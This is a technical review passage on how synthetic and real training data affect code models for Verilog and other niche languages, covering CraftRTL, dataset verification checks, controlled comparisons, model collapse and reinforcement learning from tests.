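In a method called OSS-Instruct, a model receives a fragment of real code, only as inspiration, and writes a new problem and then a solution to it. Liu, Tsai and colleagues at NVIDIA adapted the method to Verilog in *CraftRTL* (2024). They took self-contained modules from The Stack v2 that passed a syntax check and had Nemotron-4 340B, an open NVIDIA model, write a problem from each. The prompt required that the fragment not solve the new problem directly, and suggested changes such as a different bit width or type of reset. This gave 28,400 examples.

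As an illustration, suppose the fragment is a circuit that delays a signal by three clock ticks:

```verilog
module delay3 (input clk, input d, output q);
    reg [2:0] s;
    always @(posedge clk)
        s <= {s[1:0], d};
    assign q = s[2];
endmodule
```

The braces join bits together. At each tick, the register drops its leftmost bit, moves the other two to the left and takes in `d` on the right. A model might turn this into the following problem: "Build a 4-bit register that shifts right by one place when `ena` is 1 and fills the empty place with 0. If `load` is 1, it takes the value of `data` instead. A synchronous reset clears it and has the highest priority." A correct solution is

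```verilog
module shift4 (
    input  wire       clk, rst, load, ena,
    input  wire [3:0] data,
    output reg  [3:0] q
);
    always @(posedge clk) begin
        if (rst)       q <= 4'b0000;
        else if (load) q <= data;
        else if (ena)  q <= {1'b0, q[3:1]};
    end
endmodule
```

Suppose the model writes the last assignment as `q <= {q[2:0], 1'b0};`. This also joins three bits and a zero into a four-bit value, so the module compiles and can become hardware, but it shifts left. A simulation that loads 0110 and shifts once gives 1100 instead of the correct 0011. The testbench has to check the register before it empties, because after four shifts both versions contain 0000 and the faulty one would pass.

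### Problems invented from a few seeds

Self-Instruct needs almost no existing material. Liu and colleagues had Nemotron write problems, selected 50 as seeds, and then repeatedly showed the model one to five seeds and asked for a new problem. This produced 24,700 examples. Another 12,000 came from Wikipedia articles and about 100 textbooks, and 15,000 were problems with tables or diagrams.

Generating training code with a model relies on the model's existing ability in the language. Cassano and colleagues gave StarCoderBase five handwritten Racket functions and had it write five more. Four of the new functions had bugs. One converted a character to its numeric code instead of to the digit it represented, and two called helper functions that didn't exist. The sample is tiny and the model is older, but the problem is general because a model that needs more training data in a language writes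 poor code in it.

RTLCoder, which is also entirely model-written, has similar problems. Rajabi and colleagues found that 28% of its modules fail synthesis. In most of these cases the code uses a module, signal or file that doesn't exist.

Liu and colleagues checked the syntax of their 80,100 examples and used Nemotron to look for errors in the solutions. They then fine-tuned StarCoder2 15B and tested it on VerilogEval, a benchmark based on the HDLBits exercises. On the version with human-written descriptions, pass@1 rose from 37.7% to 54.7%. Two weaknesses remained, and they made training data specifically for each.

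### Examples built by rule

The fine-tuned model solved 22.2% of the 45 VerilogEval problems that contain truth tables, Karnaugh maps, state diagrams or waveforms. GPT-4o solved 27.0% of them, compared with 55.4% of the whole set. Liu and colleagues suggest that models had seen too few such examples in training. Generating more with Nemotron, a language model, hardly helped, because it couldn't read the diagrams reliably either and paired them with wrong solutions.

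A Karnaugh map is a truth table arranged as a grid. This one gives the output for three inputs:

```text
         c=0   c=1
ab=00     0     1
ab=01     0     0
ab=11     1     0
ab=10     0     1
```

Neighbouring rows differ in only one input, so 11 comes before 10. A model that reads the rows in ordinary counting order would swap the last two and design the wrong circuit, because the meaning of each digit depends on its position.

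Liu and colleagues reversed the order of work and generated the answer together with the diagram. For a Karnaugh map, a program randomly sets each cell to 0, 1 or "don't care", a marker for inputs whose output doesn't matter. Three inputs allow 3^8 = 6,561 different tables and four inputs about 43 million. The program writes one term for each 1 and joins the terms with OR. For the map above, this gives

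out = (~a & ~b & c) | (a & b & ~c) | (a & ~b & c)

The program then draws the map, sometimes with swapped rows or columns, and adds the steps from map to formula to the solution.

To make a state machine, a circuit that moves between a few named states, the program builds a random tree so that every state can be reached from the reset state. It then adds transitions until each state has one for every possible input, and writes out the diagram and the Verilog from the same graph. Waveforms come from simulating the finished circuits and recording their signals as a table over time.

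The synthetic training set contained 28,500 examples, including 12,500 Karnaugh maps and truth tables. After training, the model solved almost all new problems involving maps and state machines, but improved less on waveforms. VerilogEval is a less independent test because the researchers copied the wording of 11 of its 45 diagram problems into their templates, though they used different diagrams and solutions.

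A rule produces correct examples only if the template is correct. In two of the state machines that Liu and colleagues print as examples, the code stores four states in a one-bit register, which can hold only two values, so the circuit can never reach the other two states. In another, the problem requires one-hot encoding, which uses one bit per state, but the solution numbers the states in binary. A simulation against the diagram would have revealed the one-bit registers but not the wrong encoding, because the circuit with that encoding still produces correct outputs.

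### Repair data from the model's own errors

The other weakness was instability. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of the model from late in the same training run, 64 steps apart. The pass rate differed sharply on nearly 15% of the VerilogEval problems, rising on as many as it fell on. The wrong answers were usually close to correct, with small mistakes such as joining bits in the wrong order or not setting a register at reset.

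To target these slips, the researchers proceeded in three steps:

1. For a problem that the model sometimes solved, Nemotron compared a correct answer with a wrong one and wrote a report on the error and how to fix it.
2. Nemotron tried to repair the wrong answer with the help of the report. The researchers kept the report only if the repaired code passed the tests. Without a report, Nemotron fixed only 13% of the errors.
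3. Nemotron inserted the same kind of error into a correct module from an open-source project. The faulty module, with a problem description and hints, became the question and the repaired module the answer.

There were 847 reports, and 1,406 repair examples remained after filtering. The table shows how each kind of data changed StarCoder2's results. RTLLM is a benchmark of larger design tasks.

| Training data | VerilogEval, model-written descriptions (pass@1) | VerilogEval, human-written descriptions (pass@1) | RTLLM (pass@5) |
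|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| 80,100 model-written examples | 75.2% | 54.7% | 62.1% |
| The same, plus 28,500 built by rule | 73.9% | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| The same, plus 1,406 repairs | 81.9% | 68.0% | 65.8% |

The repair examples made up barely 1% of the data but added six to eight points on VerilogEval. Increasing their number to 7,800 brought no further gain, and neither did a second round of examples based on the improved model's errors.

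The gain may well be smaller on other tasks, because the reports came from the same benchmarks that measured the improvement. The training data didn't include the test problems, but it focused on the mistakes the model had made on them. When the researchers inserted random errors instead, the score on human-written descriptions was 59.6%, lower than with no repair data. This could be because the model learns more from realistic errors than from random ones, or because the reports contained information about the test. Testing the model on a benchmark that wasn't used to make the data could distinguish between the two explanations.

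The reports were sometimes wrong. In one about the same faulty line as in the `shift4` example, Nemotron described the error as a circular shift, in which the bit that leaves at one end returns at the other. The line only shifts in the wrong direction. The report passed the check because its proposed fix was right. The repair example based on it then contained a real circular shift, which was not the error the model had made.

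### What each check misses

A parser tests whether code follows the grammar, so it would accept the left-shifting register, the one-bit state machine and a counter that resets to 3. It can also reject good code, because free tools such as Icarus Verilog don't support the whole language.

Synthesis also checks whether the code can be turned into hardware. According to Rajabi and colleagues, 28% of the modules in RTLCoder and 43% of those in PyraNet fail synthesis, although both datasets had already been checked for syntax errors. Passing is weak evidence that a module does what it should. Of all RTLCoder modules, 11.8% synthesize to a circuit with no gates. Some of these are correct, such as a module that only rearranges wires, but others are wrong, such as an "AND gate" that outputs 1 for every input. Among the modules that produce gates, 16.3% trigger a serious warning, most often because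 several parts of the circuit drive the same wire.

Simulation tests a circuit's behavior only on the inputs it receives, and the test needs a reference to compare the outputs with. For collected code, this can be the original module, as in CodeV-R1. A newly invented problem has no original module, and Liu and colleagues found that language models couldn't write good enough testbenches to take its place.

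A formal equivalence checker searches for any input on which two circuits differ. If it finds none, circuits without memory are proven equivalent. For clocked circuits, the check in VeriLadder covers only the first 20 ticks, followed by simulations with three random input sequences of 3,000 ticks each. Two 16-bit counters that differ only in what happens after 65,535 would pass both. The check also fails modules whose port names don't match, so when the instruction didn't specify the ports, a rebuilt module could fail even if its logic was right. Adding the list of ports to the original RTLCoder instructions raised the share of matches from 26.1% to 36.7%.

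Model review is the weakest check when a model only rates code. PyraNet includes a model's quality rating for each design, but the ratings barely correlate with whether the designs synthesize (a rank correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Reviews work better with clear criteria and reliable facts. For VeriLadder, gpt-6-luna graded each description from 1 to 5 for consistency, unambiguity, completeness and verifiability, using example descriptions for every grade and circuit facts from Yosys. Claude Haiku 5.5 could rebuild fewer than 5% of the modules whose descriptions averaged below 3, but 69.3% of those whose descriptions averaged 4 or more.

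The table is based on the comparison by Rajabi and colleagues, who presented their own dataset in the same paper.

| Dataset | Size | Syntax | Synthesis | Description compared with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTLCoder | 27,000 | Yes | No | No |
| MG-Verilog | 11,000 | Yes | No | No |
| PyraNet | 692,000 | Yes | No | No |
| MetRex | 25,900 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepCircuitX | 140,000 files | Yes | Yes | No |
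| CodeV-R1 | 87,000 | Yes | Yes | By simulation, for the reinforcement-learning data only |
| VeriThoughts | 20,200 | Yes | Yes | By formal check |
| VeriLadder | 717,000 labelled, 11,247 with repaired descriptions | Yes | Yes | By formal check, with repair |

The datasets with the strictest checks are small. VeriLadder labels 717,000 designs for synthesis, but only 11,247 have a description that passed the round-trip check. The accepted designs are also simpler, with a median of 16 cells (the basic parts of a chip, such as gates) compared with 47 for the rejected ones. Strict checking therefore worsens the shortage of complex examples.

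Modules that fail a check can still be useful if the dataset records the failure. Rajabi and colleagues trained eight open models on RTLCoder designs labelled as synthesizable or not. The share of answers that synthesized rose for every model, by 11 to 56 percentage points. Empty circuits counted as successes, so the models may have learned to avoid errors without learning to design better circuits.

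To measure how much the wording of the descriptions matters, they also fine-tuned two copies of Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B on the same 10,893 modules, one with the original RTLCoder instructions and one with the repaired descriptions. On a newer version of VerilogEval, pass@1 was 39.4% with the original instructions and 44.7% with the repaired descriptions. On RTLLM, it was 31.2% and 41.6%, respectively. The model scored 35.0% on RTLLM before fine-tuning, so training on the original instructions made it worse at those tasks, even though every module in the training set could be turned into hardware.

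## Experiments that compare real and synthetic training data

A fair comparison of real and synthetic data would have to train the same base model on the same number of examples of each and change nothing else. It would also have to vary the code and its description separately, because most Verilog datasets pair real code with synthetic descriptions. Few published experiments do this. Most compare a model before and after fine-tuning, as with the CraftRTL and MultiPL-T scores, or compare datasets of very different sizes.

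Before-and-after comparisons can exaggerate what a dataset teaches. In *VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark of that name, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 46.7% of the problems with model-written descriptions. In *OpenRTLSet*, a later version of GPT-3.5 solved only 7.6% of the same problems. The model is unlikely to have lost that much skill. The prompt already contains the module's header, so an answer that repeats it may fail to compile even if the circuit is right.

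A model that fails because it doesn't know the expected format improves with almost any training data. In *OpenRTLSet*, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B scored 4.7% before fine-tuning and 42.6% after fine-tuning on about 400 modules. That is enough data to teach the format, but it can hardly have taught the model so much about circuits. The useful comparisons are therefore between models that have all had some fine-tuning.

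### Better descriptions and better code

The training experiment in *OpenRTLSet* comes close to a fair comparison. The researchers made six training sets of 11,144 modules each, then fine-tuned IBM's Granite 3.3 (8 billion parameters) and two versions of Qwen 2.5 Coder (7 and 32 billion) on each set.

Two of the sets contained the modules of MG-Verilog with their original descriptions, which models from Meta's Llama series had written. One had only a detailed description of each module, and the other also had a high-level summary and a block-by-block account. For two more sets, DeepSeek-R1 wrote new descriptions of the same modules. The last two contained modules from *OpenRTLSet*, which DeepSeek-R1 described in the same way. For one set in each of the last two pairs, DeepSeek-R1 also received a C++ translation of every module that Verilator could translate.

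Comparing the results for MG-Verilog with its old and new descriptions shows the effect of the wording, since the code is identical. Comparing the two collections with new descriptions shows the effect of the code. The table gives pass@1 on VerilogEval.

| Code | Descriptions | Model-written prompts, average of three models | Human-written prompts, average of three models | Human-written prompts, Qwen 32B |
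|---|---|---|---|---|
| MG-Verilog | Old, detailed only | 46.2% | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| MG-Verilog | Old, three levels | 52.6% | 24.6% | 32.7% |
| MG-Verilog | New | 50.5% | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| MG-Verilog | New, with C++ | 53.4% | 22.5% | 29.7% |
| *OpenRTLSet* | New | 53.2% | 27.9% | 36.9% |
| *OpenRTLSet* | New, with C++ | 53.5% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

Compared with the old detailed descriptions, the new ones without C++ raised the average by about four points on both human-written and model-written prompts. Compared with the old three-level descriptions, they raised it by 1.8 points on human-written prompts and lowered it by 2.1 on model-written ones. Describing each module at three levels with an older model thus worked about as well as describing it once with a stronger model.

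Changing the code had a small but more consistent effect than changing the descriptions. The modules from *OpenRTLSet* did better than the relabelled modules from MG-Verilog in 9 of 12 direct comparisons, with average gains of 0.2 to 5.3 points. The new descriptions beat the old three-level ones in only 5 of 12 direct comparisons.

Differences of this size may be partly chance. On the MG-Verilog modules, the C++ translations raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter model from 51.5% to 62.3% on model-written prompts, but lowered it from 35.8% to 29.7% on human-written ones. It is hard to see why the translations would help so much with one kind of prompt and hurt with the other. The researchers also state that their sample from *OpenRTLSet* beat the original MG-Verilog in every case, but on model-written prompts Granite scored 44.5% with the original three-level descriptions and at most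 44.1% with the sample.

A language model wrote the descriptions in all six sets, and people wrote most of the code. The experiment therefore can't show whether descriptions or modules written by people would be better than those written by a model.

### Synthetic descriptions in the first VerilogEval experiment

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested whether synthetic descriptions help. They took short, self-contained modules from the GitHub files used to train VeriGen, removed near-duplicates and had GPT-3.5 describe the rest, which gave 8,502 pairs of code and description totaling only 11 MB. They then fine-tuned several versions of CodeGen, an open code model from Salesforce. Some versions had been trained only on ordinary text, some also on six software languages, and some on the VeriGen corpus as well.

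The pairs helped most with models that had seen little Verilog. Models that already knew Verilog improved clearly on VerilogEval's model-written prompts but gained less on its human-written prompts, where they sometimes got slightly worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's descriptions followed the code too closely, often line by line, and rarely contained the state diagrams, waveforms and Karnaugh maps that people use.

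The test may also have favored the synthetic data, because GPT-3.5 wrote both the training descriptions and the model-written test prompts, using the same instructions. A model could score higher on these prompts by learning GPT-3.5's style. The scores on human-written prompts are therefore more informative, in this experiment and in later ones that use the same benchmark.

In a control that changed only one factor, the researchers shuffled the pairs so that each description accompanied the wrong module. They then trained the same model, a 2-billion-parameter Verilog version of CodeGen, on the shuffled pairs.

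| Fine-tuning data | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 55.9% |
| Correct pairs | 35.9% | 65.7% |
| Shuffled pairs | 21.4% | 46.1% |

Both models were fine-tuned on the same modules and descriptions, so the 14.5-point difference in pass@1 must come from whether each description matched its module. The model had already learned from these modules in earlier training, and seeing them again with unrelated text taught it almost nothing. Fine-tuning on the shuffled pairs reduced pass@10 by nearly ten points. This result explains why vague or wrong descriptions, like the many that VeriLadder found in RTLCoder, can waste good code.

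Real code still helped alongside the synthetic descriptions. After fine-tuning on the same pairs, the largest model (16 billion parameters) scored 33.9% on model-written prompts if it had previously trained only on ordinary text, 37.1% if it had also trained on the six software languages, and 46.2% if it had then trained on the VeriGen corpus as well. Adding Verilog thus raised the score by 9.1 points, compared with 3.2 for the software languages. Contamination could explain part of the Verilog gain, as it could in VeriGen's own tests.

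### Whether a larger dataset is better

*OpenRTLSet* increased its training set from about 11,000 modules to all 131,000, mostly with real code, but the gain was modest. On human-written prompts, Qwen 32B, the strongest model, rose from 38.3% to 42.4% in pass@1 and from 58.1% to 64.2% in pass@10. Granite, the weakest, hardly changed on either measure. For each score, the paper compares the full set with the best of the six small ones, which slightly favors the small sets.

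Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, found that a wholly synthetic dataset can even be too large. They started with the 27,532 instructions and modules of RTLCoder and selected a fifth to a quarter of them with a method called VeriSelector. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o writes a testbench for each module, and only modules that pass it stay.
2. A small trained model measures how far the instruction helps to predict the code. The score is the loss on the code with the instruction, divided by the loss without it. If the loss is 0.40 without the instruction and 0.20 with it, the score is 0.5. A score of 1 or more means that the instruction doesn't help, perhaps because it describes another circuit, and VeriSelector discards the pair.
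3. The remaining pairs are grouped into 100 clusters by the wording of the instruction and the structure of the circuit. VeriSelector takes pairs from each cluster in proportion to its size, starting with the highest scores, which belong to pairs that fit but are hard to predict.

The table shows the average pass@1 on three benchmarks: a newer version of VerilogEval, RTLLM and ResBench, a set of 56 practical design problems.

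| Model | Whole dataset | Random subset | VeriSelector's subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 32.3% | 33.5% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 37.2% | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| SeedCoder 8B | 37.7% | 45.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 40.2% | 43.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B | 42.5% | 45.8% | 50.2% |

All five models did better when trained on a random fifth of RTLCoder than on the whole dataset. Shen and colleagues blame the noise and repetition in RTLCoder, but a random fifth contains about the same proportion of wrong modules as the whole. The length of training is a more likely explanation. Each model went through its data three times, so the models trained on the full set received about five times as many weight updates and may have overfitted to patterns specific to RTLCoder. Training on the full set for the same number of updates as the subset would test this.

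Careful selection added another three to five points over random selection. The evidence that variety caused this gain is weaker, because removing the clustering step lowered the average pass rate by 6.1 points on RTLLM and 2.7 on ResBench but raised it by 0.5 on VerilogEval, the largest of the three benchmarks.

The reported scores also have weaknesses. RTLLM has only 50 problems, so solving one more raises a model's score by two points. Nearly all the pass@1 scores match a whole number of solved problems, such as 32 out of 56, which suggests one answer per problem even though the researchers describe generating 20. The counts in their significance test for SeedCoder imply that the model solved 24 of the 56 ResBench problems (42.9%), but their main results give 62.5%. The advantage of smaller subsets appears across five models, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

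Generating synthetic examples to fill gaps in a dataset worked less well than selecting from the existing examples. Shen and colleagues used another method to find features that the training data covered poorly, then had a model generate examples of them. Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B averaged 35.2% when trained on the same amount of this data, lower than when trained on all of RTLCoder.

The results for *OpenRTLSet* and RTLCoder don't necessarily conflict. Thousands of engineers wrote the code in *OpenRTLSet*, so extra modules are more likely to contain something new. RTLCoder's examples were generated from a list of keywords, and the later ones may mostly repeat earlier ones. The two experiments also used different training settings, so they can't show whether the results conflict.

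### Real and invented bugs

Software researchers have larger benchmarks and more real data, which makes some comparisons possible that nobody has made in Verilog. One concerns coding agents, models that edit files and run commands in a project. Developers train them on records of an agent solving a task step by step. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, compared four training sets that differ in how much of each task is real:

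- SWE-Gym uses real problem reports from GitHub projects.
- R2E-Gym uses real code changes from GitHub and works backwards from each change to a problem description.
- SWE-smith uses real projects, but the bugs are invented.
- SWE-Playground, the researchers' own set, has models invent everything, including the project, its tests and the bugs.

All four sets were used to train Qwen 2.5 Coder. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real reported bugs in Python projects, and SWT-Bench tests whether it can write a test that reproduces a reported bug.

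| Training set | Training records (7B / 32B model) | SWE-bench Verified, 7B | SWE-bench Verified, 32B | SWT-Bench, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| SWE-Gym | 491 / 491 | 10.6% | 20.6% | 3.3% |
| R2E-Gym | 3,300 / 3,300 | 19.0% | 34.4% | 3.3% |
| SWE-smith | 2,000 / 5,000 | 15.2% | 40.2% | 13.8% |
| SWE-Playground | 704 / 704 | 17.0% | 31.2% | 18.1% |

Agents trained only on invented projects learned to repair real ones. But these results can't show whether invented bugs are better or worse for training than real ones, because the training sets differ so much in size. The set with real problem reports was the smallest, and agents trained on it scored lowest on bug fixing.

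In a closer comparison, Zhu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on only the 213 SWE-Playground records that involve fixing bugs. It solved 11.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 10.6% when trained on SWE-Gym's 491 real problems. The SWE-Playground records are about twice as long on average, so the two sets probably contained a similar amount of text. By this measure, invented and real bugs were about equally useful.

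SWE-Playground's advantage on SWT-Bench probably comes from its 183 records of agents reproducing bugs, which the other sets largely lack. The 7-billion-parameter model trained only on bug fixing solved 0.7% of the SWT-Bench tasks, no more than before training, while the one trained on all 704 records solved 4.5%. Synthetic data is useful here because developers can request a type of task that nobody has collected. Public Verilog corpora have a similar gap, with few testbenches and hardly any repairs.

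### Removing the real examples from a synthetic set

Sun, Gong and colleagues (2025) examined in *CodeEvo* whether real examples still help once a synthetic dataset exists. They collected about 5,000 problems from programming websites and existing training sets. One copy of GPT-OSS-120B then wrote solutions and tests, while another reviewed them and planned new problems. They fine-tuned two models on 17,000 of the hardest resulting examples, with and without the original problems.

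| Model | Original problems | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | Included | 80.9% | 73.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | Left out | 80.7% | 71.9% | 42.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Included | 79.8% | 74.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Left out | 80.1% | 73.9% | 44.1% |

The differences are at most 1.3 points, and each score comes from a single run. On these Python benchmarks, the original problems added almost nothing to the synthetic ones.

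The experiment still relied on real data. The original problems shaped every synthetic one, even when they were left out of the fine-tuning data, and both models had learned from vast amounts of real Python during pre-training. Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B had solved 79.9% of HumanEval+ before any of this fine-tuning, which left little room for the original problems to make a difference. A model that knows little Verilog or Gleam might depend much more on such problems.

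### Libraries too new for the models

Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs*, studied a case closer to that of a niche language. They chose three C++ libraries and one Python library that first appeared on GitHub between March and June 2025, after the known training cutoffs of the models they tested. Each library has 5,700 to 14,200 lines of code, and few programs used it.

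The researchers first pre-trained a model further on the library's real source files, mixed with general material, and then trained it on synthetic tasks that DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about the library. Some tasks cover how two parts of the code are connected, some are programming tasks based on the library's own tests, and some require several of its functions together. The researchers discarded tasks whose answers misused the library's functions.

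The researchers retrained Qwen 3 14B with parts of the synthetic data missing and tested each version on 252 programming tasks to measure what each part contributed. Every version in the table had the same training on the real source files.

| Fine-tuning data | sqlgen (C++) | reaction (C++) | Hexi (C++) | LEANN (Python) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General examples only | 0.5% | 0.3% | 24.4% | 10.5% |
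| All synthetic tasks except those combining functions | 9.8% | 24.2% | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| All synthetic tasks | 22.2% | 29.1% | 47.2% | 55.2% |

After training on the real source without tasks about the library, the model could barely use two of the four libraries. The source files show how a library's functions work internally but contain few examples of how a programmer would combine them. The synthetic tasks provided those examples.

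Raw files were much more useful than described functions in the Gleam and MoonBit experiments, but that raw code was of a different kind. Gleam repositories are programs that people wrote in Gleam, so they show how to use the language. A library's own source mostly shows how the library is implemented, not how to use it. Companies with private Verilog components may face the same problem, since the code of a memory controller doesn't show how engineers connect it to a processor.

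When Ou and colleagues skipped the filter for faulty synthetic problems and answers, the score fell from 55.2% to 39.1% on LEANN and from 22.2% to 15.2% on sqlgen. The model that wrote the tasks also lacked knowledge of these libraries, so it sometimes used functions that don't exist or misused real ones.

### Predicting the cost of hardware

*SyntheticHLS* (Abi-Karam, Zhou and Hao, 2026) reports one of the more controlled comparisons in hardware, though its model doesn't write code. The model takes a C or C++ program meant to be converted into a circuit and predicts how many clock cycles the circuit will need and how many of a chip's basic parts it will use. Engineers use such predictions to compare designs without running the slow synthesis tool each time.

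The researchers trained the same type of model on different collections of 4,096 designs. The real designs came from two standard benchmarks, PolyBench with 28 programs and MachSuite with 18. Each program yields many designs because an engineer can instruct the tool to run parts of a loop in parallel or split up a memory. For the synthetic designs, GPT-OSS-120B wrote 68 programs from scratch. A second synthetic collection used the same 68 programs after nine rounds of revision meant to make them longer, more deeply nested and more flexible.

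Models trained on synthetic designs predicted the cost of the benchmark designs well, and better than models trained on benchmark designs did. Models trained on benchmark designs made large errors on synthetic ones. Of the two synthetic collections, the revised programs were the better training set. Models trained on them did better on the unrevised programs than models trained on the unrevised programs did on the revised ones.

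This result is more likely due to the variety of the synthetic programs than to their synthetic origin. The benchmark programs are few and mostly perform similar numerical calculations, while the synthetic programs cover ten fields, including cryptography, finance and medicine. A collection of 68 different real projects might have worked as well, but Abi-Karam and colleagues didn't test one. The synthetic designs may also be harder to predict, which would increase the error on them regardless of the training data. Knowing what makes a circuit large or slow is a different skill from writing one that works, so the result doesn't transfer directly to Verilog generation.

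### Model collapse

Many researchers worry that training on model output will gradually narrow what models can do, an effect known as model collapse. A language model tends to slightly overproduce common patterns and underproduce rare ones. A model trained on this output sees the rare patterns even less often, and after several generations they may disappear. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, cite earlier work in which repeated training on synthetic text had this effect.

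A small calculation shows why keeping real data in the mix can prevent it. Suppose 10% of real modules use a certain type of reset, and each model produces it only 80% as often as it occurred in its training data. If every generation learns only from the previous one's output, the share falls to 8%, 6.4%, 5.1% and so on towards zero. If a proportion r of each training set is real, the share instead settles at

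share = r × 10% / (1 − (1 − r) × 0.8)

With half the data real, the rare reset survives at a share of 8.3%. With only a tenth real, its share settles at 3.6%. Mixing in real data therefore keeps the pattern from vanishing, but a small amount still leaves its share distorted. Niche languages have little real data to mix in, and developers who add more synthetic examples further reduce the proportion of real data.

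Yu and Xiong tested a mixture of this kind on ordinary web text, training small language models on a tenth of the text that the usual rule recommends. Repeating the same text soon stopped helping, so they had a model rewrite each document, either in different words or in another form such as questions and answers, and added the rewrites to the original text. They rewarded the rewriting model for staying faithful to the source and for producing text that the model being trained had not yet learned well.

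The benefit was measured as the amount of new real text needed for the same performance. By this measure, rewriting the original text was equivalent to adding 3.4 to 5.2 times as much new text as repeating it, and the rewritten text remained about as varied as the original. For the two larger models, with 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, rewriting worked better than training on an equivalent amount of new real text. The original text was always part of the training data, so the gain supports mixing real and synthetic data, not replacing one with the other. The rewriting model had learned from far more text than the small corpus it rewrote, and a model with comparable knowledge of a rare programming language may not exist.

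For Verilog, the danger of training on model output over many successive generations is still mostly theoretical, since the usual practice is to fine-tune a model once on the output of another. Even one generation can lose variety. When Shen and colleagues sampled randomly from the RTLCoder modules that had passed their testbenches, the sample contained no examples from 12 of the 100 clusters. Strict checks can therefore remove rare kinds of design as well as complex ones.

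The table lists the experiments by what they varied. Only the first three concern Verilog generation.

| Study | Real | Synthetic | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenRTLSet* | Most of the code | All descriptions | Three models, 11,144 modules per set, with code and descriptions varied separately | New descriptions changed average scores by −2 to +7 points, depending on the old ones; new code added 0 to 5 |
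| Liu and colleagues (VerilogEval) | Code | Descriptions | The same model with no pairs, correct pairs and shuffled pairs | Pass@1 of 20.1%, 35.9% and 21.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | Nothing | Code and instructions | Five models, with the whole dataset, a random subset and a chosen subset | Random subsets beat the whole by 1 to 8 points; chosen ones added 3 to 5 more |
| Zhu and colleagues | Problem reports, code changes or projects, depending on the set | From nothing to whole projects, depending on the set | The same base models with sets of different sizes | 213 invented bug-fixing tasks did about as well as 491 real ones |
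| Sun and colleagues | About 5,000 original problems | 17,000 problems with solutions | Two models, with and without the original problems | Differences of at most 1.3 points, in Python only |
| Ou and colleagues | Library source code | Tasks about using the library | One model, with parts of the synthetic data removed | Without the synthetic tasks, scores on two of four libraries were near zero |
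| Abi-Karam and colleagues | Benchmark programs | Programs from a language model | The same type of model and 4,096 designs per collection | Synthetic designs prepared the model for real ones, but not the reverse; it predicts cost only |
| Yu and Xiong | Web text | Rewritten versions of it | Repeated text compared with original plus rewritten text | Rewriting was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much new text as repetition |

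## Reinforcement learning from tests and simulators

Further pre-training and fine-tuning both need example programs. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from tests of its own attempts, so it is limited by the supply of tasks with good tests. Such tasks are easier to find for ordinary software than for hardware, because the same tests for a problem like "print whether this number is prime" work in Python and Fortran.

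### One training step

Most projects use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or a close variant. One step works like this:

1. The model receives a task, such as the four-bit shift register, and writes several attempts, typically 8 to 32.
2. A simulator or test program runs every attempt.
3. Attempts that pass all the tests receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0.
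4. The training procedure compares each reward with the group's average.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more probable and those in worse-than-average attempts less probable.

The comparison in step 4 produces a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The table shows the advantages for a group of eight attempts.

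| Attempts that pass | Mean reward | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and the parameters don't change. The model learns only from groups with mixed results, and a rare success has a large effect. If a model solves a task half the time, 99% of its groups are mixed, compared with fewer than 1% if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

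### Agnostics: checking only what a program prints

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues built Agnostics, a single training environment for almost any programming language. It runs a program on an input and compares the printed output with the expected one. For example, one Python exercise asks for a function that identifies non-prime numbers. A language model rewrote the exercise to ask for a program that reads a number and prints True or False, with tests such as 2 → False and 10 → True. Unlike MultiPL-T, Agnostics doesn't need a test translator for each language.

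Adding a language takes a prompt and a short configuration file with the commands to install, compile and run it. Qwen 3 4B was very weak in OCaml and Fortran, so Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 some of a base model's faulty programs and added its advice to the training prompts, but not to the final test. Each of these two languages took about an hour to set up.

A separate model was trained for each language on 5,369 programming-contest problems, with 32 attempts per problem. The table shows pass@1 on 499 other contest problems.

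| Language | Qwen 3 4B: before | After | Qwen 3 8B: before | After | Qwen 3 32B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11% | 23% | 11% | 25% | 22% |
| Julia | 10% | 22% | 9% | 25% | 26% |
| R | 10% | 15% | 9% | 19% | 17% |
| OCaml | 1% | 7% | 0% | 7% | 2% |
| Fortran | 0% | 15% | 0% | 17% | 1% |

The gains are large, though the Lua figure for the smaller model somewhat overstates its gain. Two more runs with the same group size and randomness setting reached 19.9% and 21.6%.

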